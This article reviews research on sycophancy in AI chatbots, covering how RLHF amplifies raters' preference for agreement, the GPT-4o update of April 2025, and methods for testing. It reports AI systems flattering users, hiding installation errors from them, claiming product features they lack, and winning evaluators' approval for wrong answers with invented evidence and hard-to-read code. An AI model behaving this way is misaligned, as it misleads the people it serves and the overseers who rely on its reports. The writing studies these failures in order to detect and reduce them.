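| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | −0.08 and 0.00 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
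| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.27 and −0.33 | −0.18 and −0.23 |

Readers favoured chatbots that seemed enthusiastic and disliked ones that seemed to grovel. Agreement on its own made almost no difference to how much they liked a chatbot, although they saw the more agreeable ones as more empathetic. This suggests that a developer could make an assistant more appealing without making it agree more, for example by having it show more interest in the user's problem.

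The wording of the scale probably exaggerates the contrast. "Excessive flattery" is a criticism, so people who disliked a chatbot for any reason may have been more willing to accuse it of flattering them excessively. People who liked it may have been more willing to call it enthusiastic.

The near-zero result for agreement has a different limitation, because the readers were judging other people's conversations. Being told by a chatbot that you were right to skip your brother's wedding is much more gratifying than seeing it tell a stranger the same thing. Some readers may also have sided with the brother. The result therefore doesn't show that users are indifferent to agreement with their own views.

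### Agreement or good manners?

These studies leave two explanations for why people give lower ratings to assistants that disagree with them. People may want the assistant to share their opinion, or they may only want it to be polite, which is easier when it agrees. If they only want politeness, developers could teach an assistant to correct people tactfully with little loss of approval, but if they want agreement itself, even the most tactful correction will lower its approval somewhat.

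The best evidence that agreement itself matters comes from the first imagined-dispute experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which varied agreement and style separately. Replies sounded either neutral and machine-like or like a close friend. Agreement raised ratings, but style had no clear effect on the perceived quality of the reply or on willingness to use the AI again. Style had a detectable effect only on moral trust, the belief that the AI is honest and well-meaning. Agreement raised moral trust less when the reply was friendly, though this difference was barely distinguishable from chance.

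The experiment found little sign that a chatty style makes criticism more welcome, but it didn't test whether tactful wording does. A chatbot can open with "Hey there" and still criticize the user harshly, while a formal reply can acknowledge the user's reasons before explaining what they overlooked.

The ratings of the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini give some support to the other explanation. Its largest disadvantage was in respectfulness, even though it was instructed to be respectful. It was also blunter on another set of tests, where it avoided disagreeing directly with users in 54% of replies, compared with 81% for the default. But people may find a polite correction disrespectful because it is a correction. Naveed and Fain accept that their study can't separate these possibilities.

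The programming experiment came closer to keeping manner constant, because the researchers designed the chatbots to differ mainly when a student was mistaken. Students did not give higher ratings to the chatbot that agreed with them. However, the corrective chatbot was also far more useful, so students may have disliked being corrected but liked making progress, and these effects may have roughly cancelled out.

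An experiment could separate the effects of agreement, manner and correctness by using questions with known answers. Participants would first answer a tax question themselves. The chatbot would then agree or disagree with them, courteously or curtly, with both choices made at random. The invented ratings below show what each explanation predicts for users who got the question wrong.

| Reply to a mistaken user | If only manners matter | If only agreement matters |
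|---|---|---|
| Agrees courteously | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Corrects courteously | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Agrees curtly | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Corrects curtly | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The courteous correction is the most informative case. If users rated it as highly as courteous agreement, developers would have little reason to fear disagreement. The real result would probably lie between the two columns, and the gap between the two ratings would show how much approval an assistant loses by being honest.

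The experiment should also include users whose original answer was right, so that a reply that disagrees with them is wrong. If users preferred agreement just as strongly whether they were right or wrong, their ratings would reflect only agreement, not correctness. If they preferred it less when they were wrong, they would be noticing at least some of the chatbot's mistakes.

Before the experiment, people with no opinion on the questions should check that the courteous corrections are as polite as the courteous agreements. Participants can't judge this themselves, because being contradicted may change how polite a reply seems to them. Afterwards, the researchers could pay participants for correct answers to new questions and let them choose which chatbot to use. Someone who gave the agreeable chatbot five stars might still choose the one that had corrected them.

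## Does training on approval reward wrong answers?

Training on approval rewards a wrong answer whenever raters prefer it to the right one. In the experiments on agreeable assistants, that preference was usually modest, but training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the assistant.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a holiday with a client counts as a business expense, and makes it clear that they think it does. The chatbot has only two possible answers, a wrong one that agrees and a right one that disagrees. Before RLHF, it gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Raters who compare the two answers prefer the wrong one 55% of the time.

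Developers first use such comparisons to train a reward model. The usual method relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula that Chatbot Arena uses for its rankings. It makes the gap between two rewards equal to the log odds that raters prefer the first answer:

reward of wrong answer − reward of right answer = ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

More raters would measure this gap more precisely but wouldn't make it smaller, as with any directional bias.

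Developers then adjust the chatbot to earn higher rewards, but with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number β sets the size of the penalty. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one answer to the other brings no further gain. This happens when reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) is the same for both answers, which means that

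new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(reward / β)

For the two answers about the holiday, this becomes

new odds = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

If β is 0.1, training raises the raters' odds of 1.22 to the tenth power, which is 7.4. The odds of the wrong answer rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 1.86, so the chatbot now gives it 65% of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds of the wrong answer multiplied by | Wrong answers after training |
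|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

In the last row, training on the preferences of almost evenly split raters has produced a chatbot that is nearly always wrong. By the same arithmetic, if raters preferred the right answer 55% of the time, training with β at 0.1 would cut wrong answers from 20% to about 3%. As with Condorcet's voters, a small lean in either direction has a large effect on accuracy.

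Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this result for any number of possible answers. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They also show that the change depends on how unsure the starting model was. If the chatbot had given the wrong answer only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised that to 7%, a much smaller increase in percentage points than from 20% to 65%.

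They also show that training can make a chatbot more agreeable even when raters dislike the average agreeable answer. Suppose half of the chatbot's wrong answers are clumsy flattery, which raters prefer to the right answer only 20% of the time, and the other half are skilful flattery, which they prefer 55% of the time. Wrong answers then earn lower rewards on average than right ones. With β at 1, training reduces wrong answers from 20% to about 16%. With β at 0.1, it raises them to 48%, because the clumsy flattery disappears and the skilful kind becomes more common. A developer who saw flattery decline after a little training could therefore be wrong to expect more training to reduce it further.

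All this assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which real developers don't have. To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added signs that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

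They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the rewards favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This was nearly guaranteed, because they used reward scores both to sort the questions and to pick the answers. The 30% to 40% figure is more informative, although it doesn't show whether the raters were biased or the reward models had learned the raters' preferences badly. It also means that the rewards favoured correction on most of the questions.

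Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the raters' bias and leave wrong answers at 20%. But developers can apply the penalty only if they can tell which of a user's beliefs are false, so the method needs a reference standard. The researchers derived the smallest sufficient penalty but did not test it.

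### What the preference data reward

The 55% in the example is invented, but real raters seem to have biases of about that size. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

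No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. These results are good evidence that raters like agreement, but weaker evidence that they like agreement with false beliefs, because many of the users' beliefs must have been true.

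A second test used 266 misconceptions to compare persuasive answers that endorsed a misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

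The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the researchers had picked each persuasive answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. But a lot of training on approval may produce similarly polished answers. The crowdworkers were also judging responses to someone else's misconception, and a user who believed it might have found the persuasive answer even more attractive.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what they liked. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed. These results count against the simplest version of the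 sceptics' case, that optimising for approval always makes a chatbot less truthful.

More recent work also complicates that case. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at HH-RLHF and two other sets of human comparisons. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user, and the researchers checked how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one:

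| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The researchers, who work at Meta, call the preference for agreement weak and point out that agreement was often appropriate, which matters because a chatbot shouldn't dispute correct statements. But even a weak preference can be a problem. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% preference is stronger than the one in the worked example, where strong optimisation made most answers wrong. The study did not train a model on these comparisons, so it can't show how much of the preference would remain after training.

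The datasets differed most when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. For these claims, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues had suggested that this would make rewards more sycophantic, because voters who share the misconception in a question will tend to favour the answer that repeats it. The Arena result fits that idea, but the datasets also differ in their questions, raters and instructions, and across all claims the preference for agreeable responses was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF than in the Arena.

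Even raters who don't favor flattery could cause some sycophancy. If most users' claims are true, careful raters will mostly reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may learn from this to associate agreement with reward in general. It could then agree with false claims too, even if every rating it learned from was sound.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also reward bad work because they can't see everything the AI did. ChatGPT users, for example, can give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages ChatGPT consulted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF produces in such cases. Its main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user.

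Suppose a working installation is worth 10 points to the user and a failed one is worth 0. If the screen shows no messages, the user thinks there is a 75% chance that the installation worked, so they value that result at 7.5 points. The assistant could also print a long log that proves the installation worked, but this would waste time worth 1 point.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value as it appears to the user |
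|---|---|---|
| Installs the software silently | 10 | 7.5 |
| Installs it and prints a long log | 9 | 9 |
| Fails and shows the error | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and hides the error | 0 | 7.5 |

An assistant trained on this user's ratings will hide its failures, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. It will also print the log when a silent installation would have been better, which they call overjustification. They prove that if RLHF under these conditions produces less than the best possible behaviour, the assistant must have at least one of these faults. More ratings don't help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited number.

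The theory makes generous assumptions about the raters. It assumes that they know what they want, that their choices are noisy but follow their beliefs about what happened, and that their only limitation is seeing too little of what happened. Ratings would be accurate if raters knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

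An experiment with an AI shopping assistant shows what can happen when users can't check its claims. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used a simulated shop in which customers could see only the price of each product and had to ask the assistant about its features. They compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted:

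| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim a feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. Afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a customer would have learned very little from its claim that a phone supported 5G. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that RLHF had mainly made it less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

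This nearly confirms the strong claim that approval misleads once someone tunes a tool to increase it. But the researchers designed the shop so that the truth would often disappoint the customer, and they concentrated on the cheapest product, for which good news was especially welcome. Results from a small model in such a shop are poor evidence of how often a commercial chatbot would mislead people.

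### Wrong answers that passed inspection

The best-known experiment on this question asked whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers distinguished three kinds of reward:

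- True correctness came from people who had answered the reading questions without a time limit, and from a full set of tests for each program, 34 on average.
- Human approval was the verdict of evaluators who had three minutes for a reading question or ten for a program.
- The training reward was a cheap automatic substitute for human approval, since it would have cost too much to ask people at every step.

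For the reading task, the researchers tried two training rewards. One was based on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the full set. They chose this substitute because evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. It matched evaluators' verdicts about as well as the evaluators matched each other.

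The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, including teachers and editors, and 10 students with experience of programming in Python. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Correctness barely changed in any of the three versions of the experiment, but approval rose:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
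|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers on the reading task after RLHF, which is worse than chance. If they accepted, say, 80% of right answers both before and after RLHF, the likelihood ratio for their approval fell from about 2.0 to 1.2.

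Wen and colleagues examined how the wrong answers had become more convincing. On the reading task, the model before RLHF often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, it stuck to one line of argument and invented more convincing evidence, in one case statistics that an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. On the programming task, the programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs tended to pass. One wrong program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test.

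Laziness doesn't explain the result, since evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But few people could finish a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) in three minutes, so the experiment is better evidence about hurried evaluators than careful ones. It also used models with 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Evaluators judged only whether each answer was right, and might have done better if they could have marked individual steps.

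The researchers also trained models directly on true correctness. These models gave more right answers, and evaluators accepted their mistakes far less often than mistakes by models trained on the substitute reward. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But human approval rose only slightly or fell, so a developer relying on it would have missed the improvement. This was partly because the models' arguments on the reading task remained unconvincing even when their answers were right.

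In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed the findings. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no support for the original claims.

The original paper lists the question and answer options as training inputs for the reading task, but not the passage, which may be a sign of a problem. If the model and the reward model were trained without the passage, the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check the model's evidence. Persuasion would then have been the easiest way left to earn a higher reward.

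Chandna and colleagues reran only one experiment, so they haven't shown that the other results are wrong. The human verdicts are still useful evidence that confident arguments and obscure programs can fool experienced people. But the figures no longer show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. People who cite the 24-point rise for reading or the 18-point rise for programs should mention the dispute.

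### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial chatbot went wrong in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the more detailed.

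OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

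The formula for RLHF shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 lower than a candid one, and the new signal scores it 0.2 higher. If 20% of answers are flattering at the start and β is 0.1, training on the main signal alone would reduce that share to about 8%, while training on the sum of the two signals would raise it to about 40%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.

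Automated evaluations before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to launch, which it now calls the wrong decision.

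The user trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same kind of data. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If thumbs-up ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them will flatter more and do better in the trial. The dental software that agreed with human readers of the same X-rays had a similar advantage.

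OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its detailed account, published a few days later, OpenAI added that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, for example about people's mental health or emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

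User feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend, so approval data, which had helped cause the problem, may also have helped reveal it. OpenAI doesn't say which kind of feedback mattered. A few angry descriptions of what the model had said could easily be more informative than many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI said in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model.

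The episode is good evidence that a chatbot can pass a trial with users and still be unacceptably sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated them. Memory is another plausible cause, and OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question. Without any retraining on approval, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini.

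### Rewards that a computer can check

People who consider these worries outdated can point out that developers now do much of their training without raters. Programs can compare a model's answer to a maths problem with a known answer, run its code against tests, and check every step of a formal proof. Lambert describes training on such checks as the newest of three main stages in turning a raw language model into an assistant, after training on examples of good answers and then on human preferences. The middle stage, which includes RLHF, is now largely about style and preferences that are hard to measure.

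This reply is strong for tasks with a reliable check, where a modest reward for correct answers can outweigh a modest bias towards agreeable ones. In the holiday example, if a checker added 0.5 to the reward for the right answer, training with β at 0.1 would reduce wrong answers from 20% to about 1%, even though raters still slightly preferred the wrong ones.

But an automatic check catches only the errors it tests for. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the training reward for programs came from only the two simplest tests, with no human raters. Models trained on it wrote programs that looked right but failed other tests, while models trained on the full set of tests wrote better ones. The dispute over the code makes the size of this difference uncertain. An automatic reward can be as misleading as a hurried rater if it checks equally little. A check on the final answer also leaves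 the explanation unchecked, and people often rely on the explanation to decide whether to believe the answer.

Many other tasks still depend on someone's judgement:

- the tone, length and clarity of an answer
- stories, speeches and letters
- summaries and reports, where a missing point can matter as much as a false one
- advice about relationships, work or health when the right course depends on the person
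- decisions about when to challenge a user's plan or belief

Sycophancy is a particular danger in the last two. No program can verify whether someone should apologise to their brother, and the person asking may badly want to hear that they shouldn't. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

For such tasks, developers can replace human raters with another AI model that judges answers against written criteria. Shapira and colleagues say their results give some support to such methods, because the methods can avoid copying raters' biases. But the criteria can introduce a similar bias. Without mentioning sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid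 contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of criteria and on an opposite set that rewarded the reverse of each quality. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original criteria in all 20 comparisons. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and about 3 after 1,000, as one would expect if training enlarges a small bias in the rewards.

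Three percentage points is a small effect, and the researchers had chosen qualities that seemed likely to encourage agreement. Of 20 qualities chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. An AI judge therefore doesn't necessarily reward flattery, but a developer who writes "be supportive" in its instructions should check which answers the judge then favors.

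## Which tests catch what approval misses?

To find wrong answers that people like, someone has to check a sample of the tool's outputs against a reference standard and ignore how users rated them. A few dozen cases are often enough. Sycophancy needs a different kind of test because its errors follow each user's opinion. Better ways of collecting ratings can also help, though most work by adding information that users lack.

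### Checking a sample of outputs

Suppose a chain of opticians wants to know whether its new machine prescribes too much minus power. It chooses customers at random, measures one eye of each with the machine, and has an examiner who hasn't seen the reading refract the same eye. If *d* is the smallest bias worth detecting and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two results, then

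people needed = 7.85 × (*s* / *d*)²

The 7.85 assumes the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no bias and 80% chance of detecting a bias of size *d*. To detect a bias of 0.25 D when *s* is 0.5 D, the chain needs about 32 people. The shift in the study by Ohlendorf and colleagues was larger and the differences varied less, so fewer than 20 people would usually have been enough to detect it.

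For answers that are simply right or wrong, the number needed in each of two groups is

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates to compare. The next table applies this to the tax chatbot whose users liked wrong answers nearly as much as right ones.

| What the company measures | Before | After | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, checked against a reference | 90% | 60% | 29 answers |
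| Satisfaction | 89% | 86% | About 1,900 ratings |

A popular chatbot can collect 1,900 ratings quickly, but if those ratings fall, only answers checked for correctness can show whether the tool got worse or users became harder to please.

Auditors should also record the direction of each error. If a tool makes four errors in one direction for every one in the other, as Ada did, a sample of 20 errors gives an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time makes about 20 errors in 200 outputs.

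The bias may differ between groups of users. Easee's online eye test was almost unbiased for short-sighted people but 0.73 D too negative for long-sighted people. In a sample with 85% short-sighted eyes, the average bias would be only about 0.1 D, so each group that might have its own bias needs its own 32 people. Auditors should choose the groups in advance, because testing 20 groups at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average even if the tool is unbiased for all of them.

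Measuring rare, dangerous errors takes many more test cases. If a symptom checker misses none of *n* emergencies, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so 300 emergencies without a miss show only that the rate is probably below 1%. Repeated versions of one case also provide less evidence than separate cases. The 64 emergency answers in the ChatGPT Health test came from only four case descriptions, so 64 different emergencies would have given a much better estimate of the miss rate.

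A larger sample can't correct a biased reference. The optometrists in the Spanish study differed by about as much as the bias the chain wants to detect, so the chain should use several examiners and have two of them see some of the same customers.

### Changing only what the user thinks

Researchers test for sycophancy by asking the same question while changing what the user appears to believe. They don't need to ask anyone whether they liked the answer. For example, a tester could ask whether a holiday with a client is a business expense, first without giving an opinion, then as someone who thinks it is, and then as someone who thinks it isn't.

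Sharma and colleagues built an early set of such tests, SycophancyEval, in 2023. In one test, the user tentatively suggests a right or wrong answer to a factual question, or doubts the right one. Suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%, and Llama 2 had the largest drop. Testers should report the effects of right and wrong suggestions separately, because a model that follows every suggestion gains accuracy from the right ones, and in a combined score that gain can hide the loss from the wrong ones.

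Asking the same questions with and without a wrong suggestion greatly reduces the number of answers a test needs. Suppose the suggestion changes 10% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. A tester who asks every question both ways needs about 145 questions, or 290 answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, compared with almost 900 answers if the two conditions use different questions.

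In another SycophancyEval test, the user doubts the model's answer, asks whether it is sure, and then asks for a final answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. That model is long obsolete, but researchers still use the method. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) extends it to several challenges in a row, which matters because a model may keep its answer after one objection but change it after the fourth.

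A model should sometimes change its first answer, since the user may be right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore distinguishes "regressive" changes, which replace a right answer with a wrong one, from "progressive" changes, which do the reverse. A model that changes only its wrong answers is responding well to criticism.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) raises another problem with these challenges, which is that they don't distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness. A model that is guessing may change its answer simply because someone asks again. Testers could control for this by repeating some questions without expressing doubt, and counting only the extra changes that follow a challenge.

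SycophancyEval also tests feedback on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The model comments on a text, then comments on it again after the user says they wrote it, did not write it, like it or dislike it. GPT-4 judges whether each new comment is more positive than the original. The 2023 models consistently praised a text more when the user said they liked it or had written it.

Some of that difference could be ordinary tact. People are often gentler with a poet than with someone who found the poem in a magazine, and a chatbot can reasonably do the same. Failing to mention a mistake in a maths solution because the user claimed to have written it would be more serious. A tester could check for this by counting how many known mistakes the model points out with and without that claim.

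In the poetry test from the same set, Sharma and colleagues first confirmed that each model could name the author of 15 famous poems. They then asked the model to analyze each poem, but attributed it to the wrong poet. If the model repeated the wrong attribution without correcting it, lack of knowledge couldn't be the explanation.

### Both sides of a quarrel

Many disputes have no agreed right answer, but a tester can still check whether a model judges them consistently. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers were in the right, according to readers. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each post from the other party's point of view, then asked models to judge both versions. On average, eleven models available in 2025 told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to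 68% for Llama 3 8B.

The method doesn't depend on whose morals are right, which is its main advantage over comparing models with Reddit's verdicts. However, it also counts leniency as sycophancy, so a model that condemns everyone will get a perfect score. A model that clears 70% of people at random, whoever is asking, will clear both parties in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, almost exactly the average in the study.

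One of the experiments in *ELEPHANT* suggests that this problem is real. The researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared to be a party to the quarrel. If the models had been siding with the user, they should have cleared both parties much less often, but the rates barely changed:

| Model | User is a party to the quarrel | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% |
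| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% |

Cheng and colleagues tested whether this rewriting reduces sycophancy and report that the models remained highly sycophantic. The models may instead have been mostly lenient, or have accepted whichever story they were given. They may also have inferred that the user was involved, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Wrongly telling someone seeking advice that they are right is harmful whatever the cause, but a developer needs to know the cause to fix it.

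*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the other party did wrong, a fair judge could clear both narrators. Keeping only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. The test is still worth using if people check the pairs first.

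### Deference or a reasonable change of mind

A change towards the user's view isn't always sycophancy, because the user may know something the chatbot doesn't. If someone says they think their colleague will accept a job offer, a chatbot should probably raise its estimate of how likely that is. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate this kind of updating from deference.

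In one test for sycophancy, a model estimates a probability, such as the chance that a negotiation will end in agreement, under three conditions: nobody has expressed an opinion, a named third party believes the outcome will happen, or the user believes it will. If the estimate shifts more for the user's opinion than for the third party's, the extra shift counts as sycophancy.

The researchers measure shifts in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where a shift of 0.4 moves a probability from 50% to about 60%. Some of their results were:

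| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Extra shift for the user's opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The published parts don't always add up to the totals, but the contrast between models is still useful. GPT-4o mini would look more sycophantic than Phi-4 in a test that only compared answers given with and without the user's opinion. But most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion came from someone else, so by this measure it deferred to the user less than Phi-4 did.

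The third party is an imperfect control. It is only a common first name, with no expertise or connection to the case, whereas a user asking about their own colleague has real knowledge that a model could reasonably give more weight. Conversely, the control may remove some genuine sycophancy, because mentioning only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, as the researchers acknowledge.

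Atwell and colleagues also check whether a model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives the negotiation a 40% chance of success. It also says that a price cut is 80% likely if the talks are going to succeed and 20% likely if they are going to fail. After a price cut, the chance of success should be

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%

Suppose the model's estimate rises by 10 points once the user predicts success. If the estimate was already too high at 80%, the increase to 90% makes the error worse. If it was too low at 60%, the increase to 70% moves it closer to the consistent answer by accident. In the experiments, the user's opinion generally increased the error of models that had overreacted to the evidence and reduced it for models that had underreacted.

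This check doesn't require knowing how the negotiation ended, so it is useful for uncertain questions. It can't replace a reference standard, though, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. The 73% also gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, so a model that learned something from a well-informed user could score worse.

### Why one agreement score misleads

The simplest measure of sycophancy is how often a model agrees with the user. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and invites agreement. Software looks for key words and gives 1 point for agreement, 0 for disagreement and 0.5 for something in between. The study uses this score to compare a model playing different characters, which is reasonable because the opinions stay the same. But the score itself is not a rate of sycophancy, because it counts agreement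 even when the user's opinion is accurate.

Suppose users are right 70% of the time, and two models respond to them like this:

| | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model A is always right and Model B ignores the facts, but they have the same agreement score. A developer who lowered both scores would make Model A worse. Useful tests report the two middle columns separately, or use only questions where the user is wrong and separately check that the model still agrees with users who are right.

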